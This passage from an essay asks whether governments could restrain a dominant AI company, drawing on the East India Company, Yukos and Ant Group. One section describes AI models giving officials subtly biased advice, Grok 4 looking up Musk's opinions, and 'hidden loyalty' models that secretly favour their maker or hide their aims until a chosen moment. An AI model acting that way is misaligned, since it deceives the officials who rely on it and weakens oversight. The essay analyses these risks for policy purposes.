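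*Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015) found that public power plants and hospitals were 20% more likely than private ones to have committed high-priority violations of the Clean Air Act, and that public violators were 20% less likely to be fined. But governments owned the public facilities outright and didn't run them for profit, so the findings are more relevant to a nationalized AI company than to one in which the government owns a tenth of the shares.

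Tobacco companies are a closer parallel to a profitable company with a state shareholder. Japanese law long required the government to own at least half of Japan Tobacco, and *Conveying misinformation*, a 2011 study of Japanese books on smoking, suggests that this may be why Japan's tobacco controls lagged behind those of other countries. Smoking rates in Japan fell anyway. In Bangladesh, the state owned only a small part of British American Tobacco's local company, but senior civil servants sat on its board. People interviewed for *’A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’* worried that these officials had a duty to help the company grow while also making policy that affected it. Such interviews can document suspicions of influence but can't measure it, though these suggest that a board seat can create a conflict of interest even when the state's stake is small.

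A government can reduce the conflict by owning small stakes in many companies. Norway's oil fund has more than $2 trillion invested in thousands of companies, according to Zuckerman. It invests only abroad, so the fund would lose almost nothing if Norway restrained a Norwegian company. A fund that owned half of every large American AI company would lose a great deal if the United States restrained them.

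### Advice from the company's AI

Officials might also fail to act because they don't see a reason to. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to increasingly turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Politicians would still formally make the decisions. But an official who asked a dominant company's model whether to investigate that company would be relying on the company's own product for advice.

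Even a small bias in the AI's advice could matter. In the earlier bargaining example, a government gains by confronting a company only if it is more than two-thirds sure that it can replace the company's services in three months rather than twelve. If an honest assessment put the chance at 70% but the AI put it at 60%, a government that relied on the AI would hold back when it should act. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so nobody would have an obvious reason to suspect the lower figure.

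A bias like this might arise by accident. In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought, and changed the model's instructions. Users caught the problem within days because they could see the searches. It would have been much harder to spot if the model had learned Musk's views in training instead of looking them up.

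Someone might also create the bias on purpose. A model with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its user while secretly favoring someone else, such as the head of the company that made it. Forethought compares this to a human spy, except that copies of one compromised model could work in many offices at once. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their aims until a chosen moment. Forethought recommends that auditors examine models, their training data and their training code, but expects hidden loyalties to be hard to find if the company is far ahead of its auditors technically. A model like this could influence the government without any official knowing, unlike the AI that a president might openly order to obey him.

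Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks officials may have little choice about using AI. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she said events might move so fast that nobody could keep up without AI to filter the information. She worries less about the general public than about journalists and the Supreme Court, which are more direct checks on power. She wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, as well as the executive branch, to have access to the best AI.

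Wider access wouldn't solve the problem if everyone used the same company's model, because they would all get the same slanted advice. A second model from another developer would help even if it weren't good enough to replace the first. Officials could ask both models the same question and investigate any disagreement. They could also make decisions about the company without using its AI, much as judges step aside from cases involving companies in which they own shares.

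### The East India Company

The East India Company had unusually good reasons to expect friendly treatment from the British state. It was based in London, and from the 1750s it conquered large parts of India. By 1803 its army had nearly 200,000 men, more than Britain's regular army. In 1767 it agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. Estimates of the proportion of members of Parliament who owned its shares in the early 1770s range from about a quarter to two fifths.

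The East India Company began to lose its independence when it ran out of money. Famine devastated Bengal, its richest territory, in 1769 and 1770, and a banking crisis hit London in June 1772. The company couldn't meet its obligations and asked the government for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million, limited its dividends until it repaid the loan, and made its directors show ministers their correspondence about Indian revenues and military affairs. Parliament also named a governor-general and council to run Bengal. Ministers wanted more control over the company but also wanted it to stay in business, so the same Parliament passed the Tea Act, which helped the company sell its surplus tea in America and provoked the Boston Tea Party.

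The East India Company's friends could still protect it. In 1783 the House of Commons voted to put commissioners chosen by Parliament in charge of the company, but the House of Lords rejected the bill under pressure from King George III. A milder law passed in 1784 let ministers supervise how the company governed India. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, except for tea, and its monopoly on trade with China in 1833. In 1857 a rebellion began among the company's Indian soldiers, and the following year Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown.

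The process took 85 years, far too long to restrain an AI company that doubled in size every year. It was also generous to the shareholders, who received a guaranteed 10.5% dividend, paid out of Indian revenues, from 1834 until 1874. The East India Company's huge army didn't protect it from Parliament, because the army was in India, while the directors and most of the shareholders were in Britain.

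### Yukos and Ant Group

Yukos, a Russian oil company, lost everything within about four years. In 2003 it produced around a fifth of Russia's oil, and one of its main shareholders headed the parliamentary subcommittee on taxes. Its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in Russia. At a televised meeting that February, he complained to President Vladimir Putin about official corruption. He was also funding opposition parties and discussing the sale of a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. Police arrested his business partner Platon Lebedev in July and Khodorkovsky in October.

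The tax authorities then demanded more than $27 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the government auctioned Yukos's main production unit for $9.35 billion to an unknown company, which the state oil company, Rosneft, bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 and ceased to exist in November 2007. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague ruled in 2014 that Russia had used the tax claims to bankrupt Yukos, and awarded its former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has not paid.

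The Russian government depended heavily on oil revenue, but that didn't protect Yukos, because its oil fields could produce just as much revenue under a state-owned company.

China stopped Ant Group even faster. In 2020 Ant, whose payment service Alipay had more than a billion users, was about to raise at least $34 billion in the largest share offering in history. On October 24 its founder, Jack Ma, said in a speech that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its dominance. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

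Regulators had reasons to act besides the speech. Ant arranged an enormous number of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so other lenders would have suffered most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. The government went ahead even though China's national pension fund owned shares in Ant and would lose money. According to press reports, so would investors with ties to powerful political families. The government became friendlier later, when the economy was weak and it wanted technology companies to invest. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a public meeting with business leaders.

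### How far these cases apply to AI

In each case the rulers felt threatened by the company. Putin faced a rich critic who was funding his opponents, and Chinese officials faced a financial company that had grown quickly outside the rules for banks. British ministers feared that the East India Company's collapse would damage the public finances, and in 1857 they nearly lost India. All three companies also had owners and valuable property within the state's reach. Britain moved more slowly than Russia or China, and Parliament imposed serious conditions only after a financial crisis.

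These cases are famous because the state acted, so they make governments look more willing to act than they usually are. If governments had left 99 out of 100 such companies alone, Yukos and Ant would still be famous, but the companies left alone would be hard to find, since officials rarely announce that they have decided not to confront a company.

Two of the three states were also autocracies. Putin and Xi didn't need to persuade an independent legislature or court, so their cases are weak evidence of how quickly a democracy would act. But an autocracy isn't necessarily safer from capture, because a company might have to win over only one person and would have little to fear from the next election.

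None of these companies supplied the state's ability to make decisions. The East India Company came closest, because ministers depended on it for much of what they knew about India. But when Parliament demanded to see the company's correspondence in 1773, ministers could read the letters and draw their own conclusions. A government that used a dominant company's AI to read and interpret that company's records would find it much harder to judge whether it was getting the truth.

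### Rivals, voters and other elites

A company that captured the government would still have opponents outside the government. Even without a serious rival, it would face suppliers who wanted better prices, customers who resented its fees and smaller developers who wanted to take business from it. British merchants and manufacturers who wanted to trade with India campaigned against the East India Company's monopoly until Parliament ended most of it in 1813, though none of them was nearly as powerful as the company. Opposition politicians could also use the company as an issue against the government.

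Hadshar accepts that almost everyone, including many people who are powerful now, would lose if a tiny group controlled the most advanced AI, but she told Qureshi that they might still fail to stop it. They could be too slow, too distracted by a war or mass unemployment, or unable to tell a permanent shift in power from ordinary corruption. Some might also become so rich from their investments that they saw little reason to object. Such investments would probably protect an AI company less than this suggests, since many British members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company and Parliament still restricted it when it needed a rescue.

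Opinion polls suggest that politicians could win support by standing up to AI companies. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 58% worried that the government wouldn't regulate AI enough, compared with 21% who worried that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% of respondents, including 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

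These polls measure people's opinions about AI, but not how much those opinions affect their votes. Distrust can also fade. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. In the Pew survey, 62% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so even voters who distrust AI companies may not want to give officials much more power over them.

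Voters might also become less hostile to the company if they lived on payments from its profits. Hadshar describes a future United States in which elections continue but nobody has a job, and candidates compete mainly by offering larger handouts. A few oligarchs make the important decisions, and political parties use biased AI to help choose candidates who won't challenge the oligarchs. That future would require AI that can do nearly all human work. For now, the federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, so American politicians still depend on workers for revenue as well as votes.
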